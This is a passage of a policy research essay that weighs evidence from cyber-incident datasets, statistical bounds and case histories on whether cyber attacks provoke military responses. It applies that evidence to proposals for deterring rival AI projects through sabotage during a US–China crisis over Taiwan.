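# Do Cyber Operations Escalate? The Evidence, Applied to US–China Sabotage of AI Projects During a Taiwan Crisis

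## What counts as escalation, and why AI sabotage raises the question

A cyber operation uses computer networks to steal information from another party's systems, or to disrupt or damage those systems. States have run such operations against each other since at least the 1980s, and officials and scholars have long argued about whether they make war more likely. The fear is that one government will break into another's power grid or weapons programme and the victim will answer with missiles. On the public record, this has not happened between states. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, reported that no state had answered another state's cyber attack with military force. Healey (2022) wrote the same two weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but added that a change in circumstances could end the pattern. The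 closest thing to an exception is a 2019 Israeli strike on a building that Hamas hackers used, but Hamas is not a state, and Israel gave warning, so the building was empty.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers can deter each other from seizing a decisive lead in artificial intelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. A government that relies on this threat assumes that it could carry it out without starting a war. Most of the evidence for that assumption comes from operations against less important targets, in calmer times.

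### Spying, disruption, sabotage and preparation

Spying takes information and leaves the target running. An Atlantic Council history of cyber conflict describes the Cuckoo's Egg case of 1986, in which German hackers backed by the KGB stole information on American missile defences. Disruption makes a system temporarily unavailable. In 2012, Iranian hackers disrupted American banks' websites by flooding them with traffic, a method that needs no access to a bank's own network and does little lasting harm. Cyber sabotage aims to damage, degrade or delay something the target is building or running. The standard example is Stuxnet, a malicious program that Healey and Jervis attribute to the United States and Israel. It damaged Iranian uranium-enrichment centrifuges by taking over their controls.

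Preparatory intrusion means breaking into a system to make a later attack possible. The American military calls this "operational preparation of the environment", and it is the subject of *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), an article on how a US–China crisis might turn into a war. Hackers cut power to hundreds of thousands of Ukrainians in 2015 and 2016. Before the first blackout, they spent a long time inside the networks learning how the system worked. By the second, they understood the grid's control systems well enough to write code that automated part of the attack.

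Preparation matters so much because a cyber weapon is built for one target. The Stuxnet code, written for Iran's centrifuges, would have been useless against North Korea's. A state can build and test a cruise missile on its own territory, but much of the work on a serious cyber attack has to happen inside the adversary's network. A government that wants the option of a cyber attack in a future war therefore has to break in during peacetime, months or years ahead.

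To the victim, that intrusion looks much like spying. Martin Libicki, a scholar of cyber conflict at the US Naval Academy, said in a talk summarised by the Strauss Center that the two are identical at first and differ only in their later stages and aims. An intruder in a power station's control system is more likely to be planning an attack than spying, and a burst of communication with the planted code may mean that an attack is near. But *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* treats none of these clues as conclusive, since an attack can come without them and ordinary spying can produce them. An intruder's purpose can also change. The first Ukrainian blackout may have begun as espionage, with the intruders later finding another use for their access. An AI developer would face the same problem, because an intruder with enough access to copy a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has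 learned) may also have enough to corrupt them.

### What escalation means

Under Libicki's definition, as Healey and Jervis set it out, a conflict escalates when its intensity or scope increases, the increase crosses a threshold that at least one participant considers significant, and one act comes in response to another. Intensity can increase because a side commits more resources, such as troops, or because its actions, such as cyber operations, have more serious effects.

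Healey and Jervis accept the first two elements but suspect that the third, a link between act and response, is unnecessary. Iraq's missile attacks on Israel in the 1991 Gulf War support their view, since they were clearly escalation even though Israel had not attacked Iraq and was not part of the coalition fighting it. Research on cyber conflict still needs the third element. Two governments that hack each other constantly will produce many pairs of incidents close together in time, and without some evidence that one was a response to the other, a researcher could mistake them for a spiral. The question here is whether sabotage provokes a military reply, so the definition has to include that link.

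The second element, the threshold, is harder to apply because thresholds are a matter of perception and the two sides may not share them. Unless stated otherwise, the threshold below is the use of military force. Growth in the number or severity of cyber operations that stays within cyberspace is intensification. *Managing Escalation Under Layered Cyber Deterrence*, a Lawfare article, draws nearly the same line, between a target that replies with costlier cyber means and one that moves to kinetic action, meaning physical force such as missiles or bombs. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, however, counts some cyber attacks as uses of force in themselves, so its warnings about escalation include outcomes that would count here only as intensification.

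Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists comes from this difference. In 2017 Healey told a committee of the US House of Representatives that cyber conflict may be "the most escalatory kind of conflict that humanity has ever come across". Three years later he and Jervis wrote that it had not escalated into conventional fighting. Both statements can be true because cyber conflict has clearly intensified, but the record doesn't show it escalating to force. The United States began setting up its first dedicated civilian team to respond to hacking only in 1988, when its defences were thin. Since then, states have wrecked company networks, interrupted hospital care and shut down power grids.

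A state can cross a threshold without meaning to. Inadvertent escalation happens when a state deliberately does something that it does not consider escalatory but the other side does. In 1950 United Nations forces advanced into North Korea, which brought China into the war, a possibility the American government had dismissed. Historians long thought China's threshold was the Yalu river, on its border, but Chinese records later pointed to the 38th parallel, much further south. Accidental escalation happens when an act has effects that those who ordered it did not intend. In August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake, the British raided Berlin the next night, and the exchange helped bring on the Blitz.

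Cyber operations can cause both inadvertent and accidental escalation. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* describes how, in a conventional war between nuclear-armed states, a government could mistake spying on its nuclear systems for an attack on them, or malware could spread by accident from ordinary military networks into nuclear ones. Under the definitions used here, the first is inadvertent escalation and the second is accidental, though the article groups them together.

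*Wars Are Not Accidents*, an article from the MIT Center for International Studies, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts in history have broken out without policymakers' authorization. That is a good reason to doubt scenarios in which a stray piece of code starts a war by itself. It is a weaker reason to doubt scenarios in which a leader misreads an intrusion, because a leader who wrongly concludes that an attack is coming and orders a strike has still authorized the war.

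### The proposal to deter by sabotage

Sabotage-based deterrence is the attempt to discourage a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to disable the project. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed it in a March 2025 paper. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

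The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If a state racing to build it loses control of the system, every other state is in danger. If it keeps control, it may gain what Hendrycks and colleagues call a strategic monopoly, enough power to subject rivals to its will. Rivals lose either way, so they will try to disable the project before it is finished, and a state that foresees this will not try to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough, and protecting a large data centre hard enough, that something like this already describes relations between the AI powers. Whether the threat would deter anyone is a separate dispute.

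They also lay out an escalation ladder, a ranked list of hostile acts from mild to severe.

| Rung | Acts that Hendrycks and colleagues list | Kind of act |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Getting into AI developers' workplace messages, staff devices and facilities | Spying |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights; secretly degrading training runs; making chips fail more often | Spying (the theft) and cyber sabotage |
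| Overt cyberattack | Attacking data centres or the power plants that feed them; deleting code | Cyber sabotage |
| Kinetic attack | Physical strikes on data centres or power plants | Military force |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centres; threats to assets unrelated to AI | Military force, or the threat of it |

Stealing model weights damages nothing, so it is spying by the definitions above, yet the ladder places it above the line where sabotage begins. If the theft ranks as more than espionage on the ladder, a government that loses its most valuable model may well see it that way too.

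The proposal relies mainly on covert sabotage. Insiders could tamper with training data, or hackers could covertly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Training is unpredictable even without interference, which would help hide the sabotage, and the proposal expects some of these attacks, which it models on Stuxnet, to cause "minimal diplomatic fallout". It wants states to build up these capabilities to avoid using missiles, and it judges kinetic attacks "likely unnecessary". It still recommends putting large data centres far from cities in case of a kinetic attack, and it says each side must make its readiness to sabotage common knowledge so that nobody misreads an attack.

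All of this depends on the claim that a government can act on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder and stay there. But a government can reach a higher rung without deciding to, through inadvertent or accidental escalation, even though the ladder metaphor suggests that every step up is a decision. The target's government also chooses how to reply.

### Two questions, and the evidence for each

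A militarized crisis, meaning a confrontation with high stakes, little time and a raised risk of war, would be the strongest test of that claim. The United States and China are most likely to have one over Taiwan. Beijing claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force, while Washington arms it and keeps open the option of defending it. Taiwan is also central to producing the chips that AI projects in both countries depend on.

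Whether cyber operations generally provoke military force is a separate question from whether they do so when a crisis is already under way and the target is a project that a state thinks will decide its future power. Healey and Jervis argue that the second kind of question is the one worth asking. In their account, cyber operations relieve pressure in times of relative peace by giving leaders a nonlethal way to act, but become dangerous in an acute crisis, when there is more room for misperception and mistakes. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* treats a US–China crisis as a "most likely case", meaning that if cyber capabilities add to the risk of war anywhere, they should do so there. But as of 2020, the two countries had not had a military crisis since both acquired offensive cyber forces in the mid-2000s.

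So the evidence on the second question is indirect, and each kind misses something different. Datasets of incidents are the broadest kind. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, a Cato Institute paper, used data on cyber actions from 2000 to 2016 and found restraint. Few attacks sought a decisive effect, and there was little sign that attacks led to more attacks. Such datasets can show what usually happens between rivals, but they leave out operations that never became public. They may also make victims look more patient than they are, since attackers presumably choose operations they expect to get away with.

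Case histories can show what leaders weighed and the order of events, which counts of incidents cannot, but a handful of cases cannot show how often cyber operations escalate. The sabotage of nuclear programmes deserves separate treatment because governments considered those programmes vital. However, Iran, the best-known victim, was much weaker than the states that attacked it, so its restraint may be a poor guide to what Washington or Beijing would do.

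War games and survey experiments can simulate a crisis that has not happened and change one thing at a time, such as whether the enemy's first move was a cyber operation or a missile strike. Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano used both in the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019), and concluded that cyber operations have tended to give great powers off-ramps, responses that let a leader act without using military force. But participants' decisions in these exercises don't put their country at risk, and most of this research relies on American participants, so very little of it bears on how Chinese leaders would react.

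Past cases alone cannot show whether restraint would carry over to AI projects, because that depends on what caused it. One explanation is that cyber attacks have rarely done enough damage to be worth a war. It gives no reason to expect restraint after an operation that set back a national AI programme by a year. Another explanation is that cyber conflict is mainly an intelligence contest, which states tolerate as they tolerate spies. In this contest, states steal, protect and exploit information, and sabotage plays a minor part. On that view, a state might not respond with force to a ruined training run, provided it still saw the sabotage as the work of spies.

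## Datasets of cyber incidents between rival states

The most systematic way to check whether cyber operations lead to war is to list every known operation between hostile governments and record what the victims did next. The main such list is the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID), which Brandon Valeriano, Ryan Maness, Benjamin Jensen and colleagues maintain. Each entry concerns a pair of states, or "dyad", with one as attacker and the other as target. The first version came out in 2014, and the newest, version 2.0, covers 2000 to 2020.

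### What the dataset contains

The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, which announced version 2.0 of the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID), reports 433 incidents. *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)*, by Maness, Valeriano and colleagues (2023), reports 429. The difference is too small to affect any of the findings.

The dataset includes only operations by one state against a rival, meaning a state with which it has a history of hostility. It excludes crime and the work of independent hackers, though a yes-or-no variable marks operations that a third party started. One entry can cover an operation made up of many separate attacks, so the 433 entries represent far more individual intrusions. Several people search for incidents using different sources. Each entry needs a news report and, since version 2.0, a technical report.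 The team leads then check the entries and test whether the coding is consistent.

For each incident, the coders record more than twenty variables, including the attacker, target, method, objective and severity. US government agencies helped with the work, and the compilers acknowledge that they can't remove the resulting bias. But they searched for American operations in the same public sources they used for other countries' operations, and they say they list more American operations than other datasets do.

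Spying makes up 61% of the incidents and simple disruption 28%. Only 10.7%, or about 46 incidents, count as "degradation", which means damaging or destroying part of the target's networks or their functions. Degradation is the category closest to cyber sabotage, so most of the dataset's evidence on sabotage of AI projects comes from those cases.

The severity scale runs from 1, for probing a network, to 10, for mass death directly caused by the operation. Scores of 7 and above imply sustained damage at the national level, and deaths. Version 2.0 has 115 incidents at level 4, a few at levels 5 and 6, and none higher. No state is publicly known to have carried out an operation at levels 7 to 10 against another, so the dataset has no evidence on how a victim would react to one.

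### How victims responded

The figures on responses come from the older version 1.5, which the Cato Institute paper used. It covers 272 operations from 2000 to 2016. In 89 of them (33%), the victim responded with a cyber operation against the attacker within a year. Of these responses, 54 were minor, such as defacing a website or briefly flooding one with traffic. Of the other 35, 25 were American actions against repeated Russian and Chinese intrusions. American operators typically waited inside the intruders' networks, collected intelligence and then struck at a specific threat.

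No response scored above 6. Responses were rarely more severe than the original operation. Spying drew little retaliation, while disruption and degradation drew more, most of it low-level. Some victims responded outside cyberspace, with economic sanctions or criminal charges against named hackers, and the 33% does not include these.

The compilers argue that if cyber operations were escalatory, most would draw a response within a year, and the responses would be more severe than the original operations. Neither was true. But this is mainly a test for intensification, since it compares one cyber operation with another. On escalation to the use of force, the evidence is that there are no cases of it, which Healey and Jervis accept even though they usually side with the pessimists. They also cite a 2020 study by Martin Libicki on the links between cyber and kinetic attacks, which concluded that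 events in cyberspace rarely "lead to serious responses".

The one-year window makes the 33% hard to interpret. The figure may include operations that had nothing to do with the incidents they followed, and it may miss responses that victims made more than a year later or in secret.

*Cyber Strategy*, a 2018 book by Valeriano, Jensen and Maness, presents a similar puzzle. As Healey and Jervis quote it, the book found that rivals tend to respond only to lower-level incidents, and that they try to check the intrusion rather than overpower the intruder. If victims simply reacted to damage, the worst attacks should draw the most responses. Perhaps they do, but those responses are better hidden or take longer to prepare. Or perhaps victims hold back most when the stakes are highest, which would lower the risk of retaliation for sabotaging an AI project. The dataset can't show which explanation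 is right.

The dataset also records whether the victim made political concessions. They followed 4.5% of incidents in version 1.5 and 2.8% in version 2.0, or about a dozen in each. Version 2.0 therefore added more than 160 incidents but almost no concessions. According to the Cato Institute paper, every operation that won even a temporary concession came with other pressure, such as sanctions, negotiations or military threats. Most of the operations seem to have changed little for the victim, which may partly explain why so few victims hit back.

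### Do cyber operations and military force go together?

Another approach is to test whether cyber incidents and military confrontations are statistically related. If cyber operations complement force, the two should tend to occur together. If they substitute for force, states that use one should use the other less. If they are independent, rivals that hack each other should be about as likely to fight as rivals that don't.

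Nadiya Kostyuk and Erik Gartzke tested these possibilities in *Fighting in Cyberspace* (2024), using data on rival states from 2000 to 2010. They combined the DCID with the Militarized Interstate Disputes dataset, a standard record of confrontations in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. Their method separates cyber and military operations that happen at the same time from those that follow one another. The second pattern bears on escalation, because a cyber attack has to come before any military response it provokes.

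Kostyuk and Gartzke (2022), in *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, found that states mostly use cyber operations and conventional military force independently. They gave two reasons. First, the two are difficult to coordinate, because finding a usable weakness in an enemy network takes too long to keep pace with the fighting. Second, they serve different goals. Hacking is good for gathering intelligence, stealing technology and swaying opinion, but a state that wants its neighbour's land or a change of regime has to send in its army. Exceptions include the Russian operations against Georgian websites around the 2008 war, and Stuxnet, which Kostyuk and Gartzke treat as a substitute for Israeli air strikes.

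They did find an indirect connection, which they call indirect substitution. As a country's internet access grows, it becomes more likely to start or suffer cyber conflict and less likely to start or suffer conventional conflict. They argue that land used to be the main source of wealth and power, but information and skills now matter more, so states have less to gain from conquest and more to gain from hacking.

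These results are some evidence against the fear that hacking leads to war. The military data include threats and shows of force as well as fighting, so the study could also have detected cyber attacks provoking military reactions short of fighting. But it describes average behaviour, and Kostyuk and Gartzke say it isn't meant to explain individual cases. They chose the period because of the available data, and it ends in the year the United States set up its Cyber Command, before the blackouts in Ukraine. Their explanation also fits a Taiwan crisis badly. A government ready to fight over an island still thinks some territory is worth a war, and in such a crisis it could want to sabotage a rival's technology and use force at the same time.

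Studies of wars already under way have mostly reached similar conclusions. *Invisible Digital Front* (2017), by Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov, compared the timing of cyber attacks and fighting in Ukraine. It found that the attacks had no discernible effect on what forces did on the battlefield, and that hackers on both sides struggled even to react to events there. Data from Syria gave similar results.

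Kostyuk and Dainotti studied internet outages during the war in Ukraine in 2022 and 2023. They found that combatants were more likely to disrupt internet access during mobile offensives, and more likely to leave it alone when the front was static, because they wanted the network for coordination, intelligence or deception. Shelling and power cuts also cause outages, so this doesn't show that cyber attacks follow the fighting. It does suggest that the independence Kostyuk and Gartzke found between the two in the 2000s may not last. Kostyuk and Gartzke expected this because they thought armies would get better at combining cyber attacks with fighting.

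*Visualizing Hybrid Threat Dynamics*, a 2026 working paper, also compares cyber incidents with physical conflict across many countries, but it is exploratory and looks only for trends and correlations. The wartime studies cannot show whether a cyber attack would start a war, because they cover only wars that had already begun.

### What the datasets miss

Many cyber operations never become public. Valeriano and Maness (2018), in *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data*, accept that researchers can't observe failed attempts or intrusions still in progress, and they don't claim that their data are complete or unbiased. They argue that an undetected attack matters less for the study of conflict because it can't put pressure on the target state. An undetected attack also can't provoke the target government to retaliate.

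Intrusions that a government detected but kept secret are harder to account for. If the government did nothing or responded in secret, including the case would only add to the record of restraint. The omission would be serious if a government had used force because of a secret intrusion and given another reason in public. Nobody can rule that out, but military force is hard to hide, and a government that has just used it usually wants to say why. Secrecy therefore casts more doubt on the 33% response figure than on the finding that no state has answered with force. Healey and Jervis also allow for secret responses when they describe the reactions to the most provocative incidents as mild, "or perhaps covert and not yet known".

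A different problem is that the severity scale measures damage, with death at the top, and not how much an incident matters to the victim. Secretly corrupting a rival's training run would kill nobody and cause no blackouts, so it would probably score well within the range that victims have tolerated so far. Yet the victim might think it had lost the most important race of the century. States have tolerated level 4 incidents against banks, websites and ministries, but that is weak evidence of how a government would respond to a level 4 incident against a project it considers vital to its future.

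The most serious problem is that the datasets omit operations that attackers decided against because they expected them to provoke force. Suppose, for illustration, that states consider 100 operations, 10 of which would provoke a military response. If planners spot and drop nine of the 10, they carry out 91 operations and one draws a military response, a rate of about 1%. If they spot and drop only five, they carry out 95 and five draw a military response, a rate of about 5%. The victims are equally ready to use force in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the planners' judgement.

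There is evidence that at least one major attacker did screen its operations like this. Presidential Policy Directive 20, which Barack Obama secretly issued in October 2012, allowed offensive cyber operations only under certain conditions and after officials from several agencies had vetted them. Its guidelines aimed to keep the effects nonlethal and limited, which the Cato Institute paper interprets as a clear attempt to avoid escalation. In August 2018 Donald Trump gave the military much more freedom to launch such operations, apparently with little consultation between agencies. The paper warned that this would make escalation more likely. The response figures from version 1.5 stop in 2016, so they can't show the effect of the change. Version 2.0 includes two years under the looser rules and has no incident above level 6, which is mild evidence against the warning.

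Whether the restraint came from victims or attackers matters a great deal for sabotage-based deterrence. If victims tend to tolerate cyberattacks, a state can sabotage an AI project with some confidence that its rival won't escalate. But if attackers avoided risky operations, the record shows only that operations chosen for their low risk turned out to be low-risk. An attack large enough to stop a rival's bid for AI dominance may be the kind that careful planners have been cancelling.

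Nuclear weapons may also explain part of the restraint. Valeriano and Maness cite a 2016 study by Pytlak and Mitchell, which found that the presence of nuclear weapons best predicted which rivals would engage in cyber conflict, and that the intensity of the rivalry did not predict it. If so, many of the victims in the data had to weigh a military response against the risk of nuclear war. The United States and China would face the same risk, so this part of the record may apply to them better than the rest.

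Larger datasets have appeared since version 2.0. The *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, lists 3,416 incidents between 2000 and 2024 and includes a file arranged by pairs of states. Entrikin and Lucyshyn's *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0* reported 16,382 events as of February 2026. Both datasets are useful for studying cyber threats in general, but they can't solve the problems above. The Maryland database covers far more than hostile acts by governments. The European file lists an incident several times if it hit several countries, so counting rows would overstate the number of separate incidents. A longer list also can't include operations that planners called off.

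### How much zero military responses can show

Even a complete record would leave some uncertainty, because an outcome that has never happened may still be possible. Suppose that each operation of a certain kind has the same probability p of provoking a military response, and that the operations are independent of each other. The chance of seeing no military response in n operations is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The largest p that fits the record at the usual 95% level of confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

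p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The table applies the formula to several sample sizes. If no comparable case led to a military response, the upper bound is about 1% with 300 cases and about 45% with five. The table is an illustration, not an estimate of the real risk. It assumes that no incident in the DCID led to a military response, in line with Healey and Jervis's account.

| Cases with no military response | Example | 95% upper bound on the rate |
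|---|---|---|
| 433 | Every incident in DCID version 2.0 | 0.7% |
| 300 | Illustrative | 1.0% |
| 46 | Degradation incidents in version 2.0 | 6.3% |
| 20 | Illustrative | 13.9% |
| 5 | Illustrative | 45.1% |

An upper bound of 45% means only that five cases without escalation can't rule out a risk that high. Laplace's rule of succession, a common way to estimate the risk itself, gives 1/(n + 2) after n cases without escalation, for someone who starts with no idea of the rate. That is about 0.3% for 300 cases and 14% for five. The estimate would be lower for someone who already has good reason to think that states avoid war over hacking, and higher for someone who expects a Taiwan crisis to change how governments think.

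The 0.7% bound treats all 433 incidents as comparable cases, but most were spying, and a state's reaction to spying on a ministry is a poor guide to how it would react if a rival wrecked something it values. Some incidents also took place during wars, when the two sides were already using force, so they can't show whether hacking would have provoked it. The incidents aren't independent either, because a few states account for many of them. If Chinese leaders have a settled policy of not answering American cyber operations with force, a dozen American operations against China are closer to one observation of that policy than to twelve.

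The best comparison for AI sabotage would be an operation that badly set back a programme its owner considered vital, carried out by a rival the owner could attack in return. Stuxnet did that kind of damage to Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran was arguably unable to attack the perpetrators in return. There are probably no more than a handful of other comparable cases, which puts the evidence near the bottom row of the table.

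Even if each cyber operation has at most a 1% chance of provoking a military response, a policy of sabotage could still be dangerous. Deterrence by sabotage may need repeated attacks, because a rival can restart a training run or rebuild a data centre. If the chance were 1% per attack and the attacks were independent, 50 attacks would have about a 40% chance of provoking at least one military response (1 − 0.99^50).

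### The argument that cyber conflict has been intensifying

Healey and Jervis see steady escalation in the same history. They compare four years spaced a decade apart, counting the people in the US military's central cyber force and describing the worst incidents of the time.

| Year | US central cyber force | Incidents that Healey and Jervis cite |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | None | The Morris Worm, an early program that spread across the internet; the Cuckoo's Egg case |
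| 1998 | 25 | Moonlight Maze, a Russian spying campaign against the Defense Department |
| 2008 | 900 (by 2011) | Buckshot Yankee, a Russian breach of classified American networks; a Russian attack on Estonia |
| 2018 | At least 6,200 | Stuxnet; North Korea's attack on Sony; two blackouts in Ukraine; an attack on the opening of the Winter Olympics |

Incidents that alarmed officials in one decade looked modest in the next. The original American cyber command began with a couple of dozen defenders and grew into an organisation that also attacks. Other countries, including China, Iran, the United Kingdom, France and Vietnam, also set up cyber commands. Healey and Jervis find no sign that the growth has levelled off.

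One of the three objections they answer is that few of these incidents were demonstrably retaliation for others. They reply that incidents nonetheless drove governments to build larger forces and adopt more aggressive strategies. Stuxnet provoked a build-up in Iran, according to the general who then led the US Air Force's cyber operations, and Cyber Command justified its more active strategy by pointing to what its adversaries had done. This is plausible, and it is how an arms race works, but the connection is looser than the one at issue here, between a particular act of sabotage and a particular military response.

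Another objection is that the incidents broke no explicit rules. Healey and Jervis reply that a government can decide after the fact that an act was intolerable. Iran had not announced that destroying its centrifuges by cyber attack was forbidden, and the United States had not listed its election system as critical infrastructure before Russia interfered in 2016. The same could happen with AI projects. Unless governments say beforehand which acts against these projects they would treat as an attack, a saboteur may learn that an act counts as one only after committing it.

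The last objection is that attacks grew because the internet did, since more computers mean more targets and more defenders. Healey and Jervis answer by comparing two similar operations. In 2008 China, and possibly Russia, broke into the American presidential campaigns to collect information. In 2016 Russia stole emails using familiar methods, but took a new risk by publishing them to influence the election. Two cases can't prove a trend, but they show that technology isn't the whole explanation.

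The DCID offers some support. The number of level 4 incidents rose by 117% between versions 1.5 and 2.0, and their share of the dataset grew from about a fifth to more than a quarter. Some of that rise could come from how the dataset was rebuilt, since the compilers also added incidents and sources for earlier years. Incidents in the middle of the scale have become more numerous, but the highest four levels are still empty.

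How much escalation a researcher finds depends heavily on how they define it. In *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation*, Arfaoui, Engebretson and Harrath (2026) classified 54 publicly documented campaigns from 2007 to 2025. Two people coded each campaign separately. They first decided whether it counted as cyber conflict, then applied a fixed rule based on its operational impact, its ties to a state or a proxy, its link to a crisis, and whether it was sustained. The study labelled 33 campaigns escalatory and 15 not escalatory, and excluded six as ineligible.

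The two coders' escalation labels scored 0.948 on a measure where 1 is complete agreement, so the rule is clear enough for different people to apply consistently. But a campaign can meet the rule without anyone using force. According to the study, it finds more escalation than research on military crises does because it counts campaigns below the level of armed conflict. The 33 cases are evidence of hostile campaigns tied to crises, and they don't contradict the finding that no state has answered a cyber attack with missiles.

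Healey and Jervis disagree with the optimists mainly about what will happen in future. States have tolerated worse attacks in each decade, which could mean that their tolerance is very high or that they are moving towards a limit nobody has identified. Each serious attack that passes without a military response makes very high tolerance a little more likely, but only for attacks of that severity on that kind of target.

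## Cases of cyber attacks during crises and wars

The most useful cases are those in which a military response was plausible or actually happened. Cyber operations play three roles in them. A cyber attack is a trigger if the victim answers it with force, a substitute if the attacker could have used force instead, and support if a government has already decided to use force and hacks the enemy to help its aircraft or troops. Only trigger cases directly test whether sabotage provokes a military reply. Substitute cases show how the attacker chose between its options. Support cases can look like escalation because the hacking and bombing happen hours apart, but the decision to use force came first.

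### Attacks that could have triggered force

North Korea has launched major cyber attacks on South Korea at least four times, twice when the countries were close to fighting. In 2010 a torpedo sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan*, killing 46 sailors, and North Korean artillery later shelled the island of Yeonpyeong. South Korea fired back and promised a harsher response next time. Less than four months later, in March 2011, an attack known as Ten Days of Rain flooded the websites of South Korean ministries and banks with traffic until they stopped responding. The Dark Seoul attack came in March 2013, weeks after a North Korean nuclear test and days after the North declared the 1953 armistice void. It wiped tens of thousands of computers and disrupted banks and broadcasters.

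South Korea responded to both attacks by blaming the North, either officially or through public hints. This is weaker evidence against cyber attacks as a trigger than it looks, because South Korea hadn't used force over the *Cheonan* either. A government that held back after losing 46 sailors was unlikely to fight over wiped hard drives, and Seoul was within range of the North's artillery in both cases. The damage also passed quickly. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan 2019) cites an assessment that the banks hit in 2013 all stayed in business and recovered fairly quickly.

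In July 2022, Iranian state hackers wiped data on Albanian government networks and took down the website Albanians use for public services, apparently because Albania shelters an exiled Iranian opposition group, the Mujahedin-e Khalq. In September, after an investigation of about seven weeks, Prime Minister Edi Rama broke off diplomatic relations with Iran and gave its diplomats 24 hours to leave. This was apparently the first time a state had cut ties over a cyber attack. The United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry, and hackers then attacked the Albanian police's computer systems.

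Although the attack destroyed data and killed nobody, Rama later said that his government had considered invoking Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all, before deciding against it. Albania could do little to Iran militarily without its allies. NATO has said that a cyber attack could trigger Article 5, but has left the threshold vague.

The attack on France in October 2026 did more physical damage. Overnight on 11–12 October, hackers changed the defrost settings on refrigeration controllers at about 700 shops and other food businesses. According to IBTimes UK's *France Warns Iran of Possible Undisclosed Response After Supermarket Cyberattack*, some equipment reportedly reached 50°C for about six hours, and the tampering started at least 15 fires. Food losses totaled tens of millions of euros. The hackers also disrupted several small hydroelectric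 plants, with moderate effects.

On 9 November, French authorities blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026) reported that France had summoned Iran's ambassador and would seek European sanctions. Prosecutors requested international arrest warrants. Foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot called the operation "a major attack on the nation's interests", and said the next day that France ruled nothing out, including measures it might never disclose. Iranian officials called the accusation "baseless and biased", according to ABC News' *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France* (2026).

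France has nuclear weapons and could strike Iran, so its decision to respond through diplomats and prosecutors is better evidence of restraint than Albania's response. But the case is recent, and a covert response might not become public for years. France also took four weeks to name the attacker. Borghard and Lonergan argue that such delays let tempers cool and give leaders time to consider alternatives. A government in a military crisis would already have an obvious suspect and might not wait four weeks for proof.

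Governments can also avoid pressure to respond by blaming nobody. In August 2026, refrigerators at shops on American military bases overheated in much the same way. Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026) reported that American officials suspected Iran, but the Pentagon had not confirmed a cyber attack. TechRadar's *France accuses Iran of supermarket freezer hacking* reported that in the same month, one attack took a British power plant offline for several days and another hit more than 30 water utilities in Minnesota. None of these incidents is known to have drawn a military response.

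### Military strikes on hackers

In two earlier cases, a government bombed hackers. On 24 August 2015, an American drone strike in Syria killed Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who had joined the Islamic State, published personal details of American military staff and encouraged followers to attack them. A strike that December killed Siful Haque Sujan, another of the group's hackers. The United States had already been bombing the Islamic State for a year, so it was choosing which members of an enemy force to target. Hussain was also a recruiter who encouraged attacks in the West, and he might well have been a target even if he had never hacked anything.

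Israel's strike on a Hamas cyber unit on 5 May 2019 comes closer to being a military reply to a cyber attack. The Israeli military said that it had blocked a Hamas cyber attack and then bombed the building where the hackers worked. Since the attack had already failed, the strike was more likely meant to punish Hamas or prevent later attacks. But that weekend Gaza's armed groups fired hundreds of rockets and Israel hit hundreds of targets, so we can't know whether Israel would have bombed the building without that fighting.

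Borghard and Lonergan point out that neither the American nor the Israeli strikes widened the conflict, and that neither targeted group had much capacity to escalate in return. The cyber attacks were therefore triggers only in the narrow sense that they may have determined which people or buildings a government hit in a conflict it was already fighting.

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. On 5 March, Israel said it had struck a compound in eastern Tehran that contained the IRGC's cyber headquarters along with intelligence and other military offices. The Straits Times' *Iranian hacking outage coincided with Israeli military strike* reported that internet addresses linked to Iranian hacking groups went offline that day, some within the same hour. The strike was part of an ongoing war, and the article does not link it to a particular cyber attack.

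A more important claim is that another strike in that war was retaliation for a cyber attack. On 11 March, hackers calling themselves Handala attacked Stryker, an American medical equipment maker. The Cipher Brief's *Iran's Digital War Machine Targeting U.S. Infrastructure* reported that they wiped nearly 80,000 devices and that emergency crews in Maryland lost a system for sending heart readings to hospitals. NDTV's *Iran Avenges Minab School Massacre With Devastating Data Wipe Attack On US* lists Homeland Justice, the name used in the Albanian attack, among the group's aliases. A Czech technology column, Lupa.cz's *Přechod k fyzické eliminaci hackerů, ruská kyberpevnost a dezinformační klony*, stated that a missile strike then killed Seyed Yahya Hosseini Panjaki, the deputy intelligence minister said to run the group, in direct retaliation for the Stryker attack.

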